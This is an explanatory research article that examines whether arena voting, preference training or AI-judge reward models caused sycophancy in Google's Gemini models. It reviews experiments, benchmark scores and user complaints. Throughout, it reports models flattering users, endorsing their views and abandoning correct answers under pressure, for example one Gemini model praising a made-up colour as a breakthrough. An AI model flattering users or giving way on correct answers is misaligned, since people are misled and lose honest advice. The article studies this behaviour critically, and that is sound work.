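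Experiments outside the arena have produced conflicting results on how much flattery people want. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the model seldom mentioned the other person or their point of view.

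Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people slightly disliked extra flattery. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot and others consulted one told to be more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again.

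The two results are compatible. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment already gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, so the experiment compared some flattery with a lot of it. People may like a moderate amount and find more unhelpful. They may also want support in a quarrel but information about an investment. If arena voters behave the same way, a company whose model is already agreeable would gain nothing by making it flatter users more.

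Conlon and Schwardmann also found that flattery did less damage than most of the experts they surveyed had expected. On average, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination and made their answers to objective questions more accurate. The more sycophantic version moved people less from their first inclination. A flattering assistant can evidently still give useful advice, at least in decisions like these, so evidence that Gemini flatters users is not by itself evidence that it misleads them.

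### What training adds

If preferences are the main source of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic when it learns from them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests at each stage, which gave nine comparisons.

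Before preference training, when the models had learned only from example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest rise was Tülu 3's, from 84.8% to 92.0%, on a test of whether a model repeats the user's political and philosophical opinions. Tülu 3's score fell from 50.9% to 45.1% on a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure.

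This weakens the usual explanation, but human preferences could still be a cause. Developers often use an existing assistant to write the example answers, as Google did when a larger model wrote most of those for Gemma 2. If that assistant had learned to flatter from human preferences, its examples could pass the habit on before the new model's own preference training began. The three models also have at most 8 billion parameters and learned directly from fixed pairs of answers, whereas Google trains Gemini against reward models. Reflection's experience with Beam showed that training against reward models can strengthen a habit much more than the original preferences would.

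A reward model can also introduce sycophancy without any human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 31,000 prompts from the arena and Anthropic's dataset, with an AI judge scoring the answers. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or empathy, they trained one copy with a judge instructed to emphasize the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing at 1,000.

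Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 6 points. The researchers had not mentioned sycophancy when they asked another model to write the judge's instructions, but the instructions for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged the user's position, and those for social harmony told the judge to avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows how sycophancy can enter training but not how often it does.

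The experiment is relevant to Gemini 2.5 because Google also used language models as judges to train it. If those judges were instructed to reward support or a pleasant tone, Gemini could have learned to flatter users without any arena data.

No direct evidence shows whether choosing between private variants increases flattery, because outsiders have never seen the variants' scores. The effect would probably be small if flattery has little influence on votes. If differences in flattery explained 1% of the variation in the variants' arena scores, the best of ten would be about 0.15 standard deviations more flattering than the average variant. The effect could add up over many releases, but only if each new model started from the last winner and nobody corrected the drift.

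### Giving way, praising and endorsing

The best-known tests measure different kinds of sycophancy, so a model's rank on one may not match its rank on another. For example, a model can defend a correct sum against an insistent user and still overpraise the user's bad poem. *PARROT* (2025) summarizes Syco-bench, a set of four sycophancy tests whose results had correlations below 0.3, which means that a model's result on one test explains less than a tenth of the variation in another.

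SycEval tests whether a model changes its answer to a mathematical or medical question when a challenger disputes it with increasing force, ending with an invented citation. SycEval reported sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of these were changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which is usually what a user would want. The more useful figure is the rate at which a model abandons correct answers, though this does not measure flattery either. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a competing test, points out that a model can praise the user excessively and still pass SycEval if it keeps its answer correct.

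*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive protection of the user's "face", or desired self-image. A model can protect face by agreeing and sympathizing, or by avoiding a direct answer that might hurt. According to Yang and colleagues, the test includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum's readers had judged against the poster in every case. These posts are a good way to catch a model that endorses bad conduct. But the test also scores emotional validation, and a kind answer that includes honest criticism could count as sycophantic on that measure.

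### How Gemini models scored

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison covers all three kinds. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement about facts, morality, the user's beliefs about themselves, the user's work and the nature of AI. In one, a student with three days left to submit a college application wants to build the essay around an unsupported statistic. The users in the messages also differ in how open they seem to correction. The overall figures below are averages over three equal groups, one of which is moderately open users.

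| Model | Overall rate of inappropriate agreement | User open to correction | User hostile to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.9% | 36.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 30.9% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 42.3% | 22.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 19.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.4% | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.2% | 13.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | 2.0% | 12.3% |
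| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed inappropriately about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more than four times as often as GPT-5.2. These rates do not measure how often the models do so in ordinary use, because every test message contained a claim that a model should not simply agree with. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all received the same messages.

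The researchers also tried adding a paragraph about the user before each message, as an assistant with memory might. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate by about 9 percentage points, to 34%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2 points, to 50%. All 14 models became more agreeable. A typical arena conversation starts with no information about the visitor, so even a perfectly fair arena ranking would not reflect this source of flattery.

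*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) is an independent researcher's audit of eight Gemini models that tracks different kinds of sycophancy separately across three generations. Keough gave the models 350 prompts in seven categories and scored each answer from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

| Generation | Mean, all prompts | Demands for praise, Flash | Demands for praise, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
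| Gemini 2.0 | 1.90 | 2.77 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.64 | 3.66 | 4.15 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 2.01 | 2.64 | 3.19 |

These scores are for models without extra instructions. The audit included no Pro model from the 2.0 generation, which could have made that generation look better than its successor, but the Flash models show the same rise and fall.

Across all the models, excessive praise was a much bigger problem than endorsing bad conduct. Demands for praise produced a mean score of 3.27, and errors of logic 2.29. Requests to approve of something unethical the user had already done scored 1.81, and requests for help with unethical plans 1.72. When a user claimed to have invented a colour called Blellow, one Gemini model called it a breakthrough and compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci. A safety test limited to agreement with dangerous ideas would not detect this kind of harmless nonsense.

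Keough used a Gemini 3 model as the judge, which could favour its own generation. He checked it on 608 answers against DeepSeek V3, which was slightly more lenient but agreed with it 93.3% of the time on a weighted measure. The judge's scores matched human ratings less closely, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.37 within each generation, though Keough had deliberately picked answers on which the judge was unsure. Two of his tables also give different figures for how often the models resisted demands for praise, 57% in one and 80 to 90% in the other. The exact scores are therefore doubtful, but the decline from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 matches what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with other prompts and a different judge model.

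There is less evidence on Gemini 1.5, the first generation to lead the arena. The trade publication EMARKETER reported that ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash along with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open models, and found high levels of social sycophancy in all of them. According to *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026), an online research log, a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study of 11 models found Gemini 1.5 the least sycophantic. The log's account is second-hand, and neither source establishes how the experimental Pro checkpoints of 2024 behaved.

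Users also noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro flattered them. One developer complained on Google's forum, in *Uncontrollable and Formulaic Sycophancy from Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that the model kept praising him no matter how plainly he asked it to stop. He compared the problem to a "gradient explosion" of praise. A customer of the search company Kagi, which offers Gemini through its own assistant, wrote in *Gemini Pro 2.5 conversational tone is a significant regression* that the preview had been balanced but the full release praised everything he wrote.

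The Kagi customer's complaint fits the June update, which changed the model's style. But Google said that the June preview and the stable release were the same model, so if the model was responsible, the customer must have been remembering an earlier preview. He also asked whether Kagi had changed its instructions to the model, which could have had the same effect. Neither Keough nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues report separate results for the March, May and June versions, so their tests do not show when the flattery began.

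Two informal assessments suggest that Gemini 3 flatters users less than its predecessor but more than its rivals, the same pattern that the comparison of 14 models showed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog reported that Gemini 3 had a middling result on Spiral-Bench, an AI-judged test of sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the maximum score for sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude* found Gemini 3 more agreeable than ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on all five of its prompts, though five is a very small sample.

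### Google's claims about Gemini 3

Google presented Gemini 3 in November 2025 as a model that would not flatter users. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the launch post by Sundar Pichai and the heads of Google DeepMind, described its answers as "trading cliché and flattery for genuine insight", and a later passage on safety claimed "reduced sycophancy". The post also gave the model's arena score, so Google was claiming that the model won more votes while flattering users less.

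The post gave no figure for sycophancy and referred readers to the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has no measurement of it either. The closest is a score for "tone", which improved by 7.9% over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this measures how objective the model sounds when it refuses a request. A model could score well on it and still flatter its users. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the same measures, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* again reports better "safety and tone".

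Google may have measured sycophancy internally, and the independent results suggest that it did reduce it, as it claimed. But they do not support the stronger suggestion that Gemini had stopped flattering users. In Keough's audit, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 3.19 when users demanded praise, and its generation of models as a whole was no less sycophantic than Gemini 2.0.

The Gemini 3 Pro card gives more detail about training data. It lists human-preference data for post-training, and the training data as a whole includes people's interactions with Google's models, subject to its privacy policy and users' settings. Google therefore has a large source of user feedback separate from the arena. The card does not specify whether Google learned preferences from those interactions or included any arena votes. If Gemini 2.5 was trained on a similar mix, its flattery could have come from the feedback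 of Google's own users, much as OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery partly to feedback from ChatGPT users.

Google could also reduce flattery without retraining. Keough found that an instruction to put truth before agreement and challenge false premises lowered the Gemini models' mean score from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer instruction telling the models to check facts and decide on a stance before answering lowered it only to 1.42. Developers building on Gemini can add such an instruction to their products, but most Gemini app users probably never will.

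### Whether the arena is the cause

Models from companies with quite different records on LMArena also flatter users, so a high flattery score for Gemini 2.5 Pro would not establish that the arena was the cause. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant upward trend after 2024. When Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's, it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3. Human preferences in general, example answers and the instructions given to AI judges could each produce this pattern without the arena.

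A model does not need to flatter users to win arena votes. The strongest evidence is Claude Opus 4.6, which led the arena's text ranking in April 2026 but agreed inappropriately in only 0.2% of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third, with a rate of 24.4%. Gemini 3 Pro also entered the ranking 50 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while independent tests recorded less flattery from the new generation.

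These examples do not rule out that flattery helps. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were also more capable than earlier models, and better answers could have won them more votes than flattery would have. Flattery and arena results both rose between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, which fits the suspected chain, but results in mathematics and science rose too. Two generational changes are too few to separate the effect of flattery from that of capability.

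A better comparison would measure sycophancy in successive Gemini checkpoints and compare the results with their arena scores from the same period. No published study appears to have done this. Keough's audit gives sycophancy scores by generation, but each generation differs from the last in its data, size and training methods. Checkpoints a few weeks apart are more alike, so a change in flattery would have fewer possible explanations.

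The set of 3,298 messages is large enough for such a test. If two checkpoints each agreed inappropriately about half the time, chance would rarely separate their rates by more than 2.4 percentage points. The small number of checkpoints is a bigger problem. With only the March, May and June versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between flattery and arena score would have to reach 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten models, 0.63 would be enough. Google had at least that many private variants on the arena in early 2025 and received their scores, so it could make this comparison if it kept the models.

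Even a strong correlation between arena scores and flattery would not show that the votes caused the flattery, because one change in training can raise both. To isolate the effect of the votes, Google would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether arena preferences influenced the reward, then give both the same sycophancy tests. Outsiders could try this with an open model and the arena's public votes, although the result might not hold for a model as large as Gemini.
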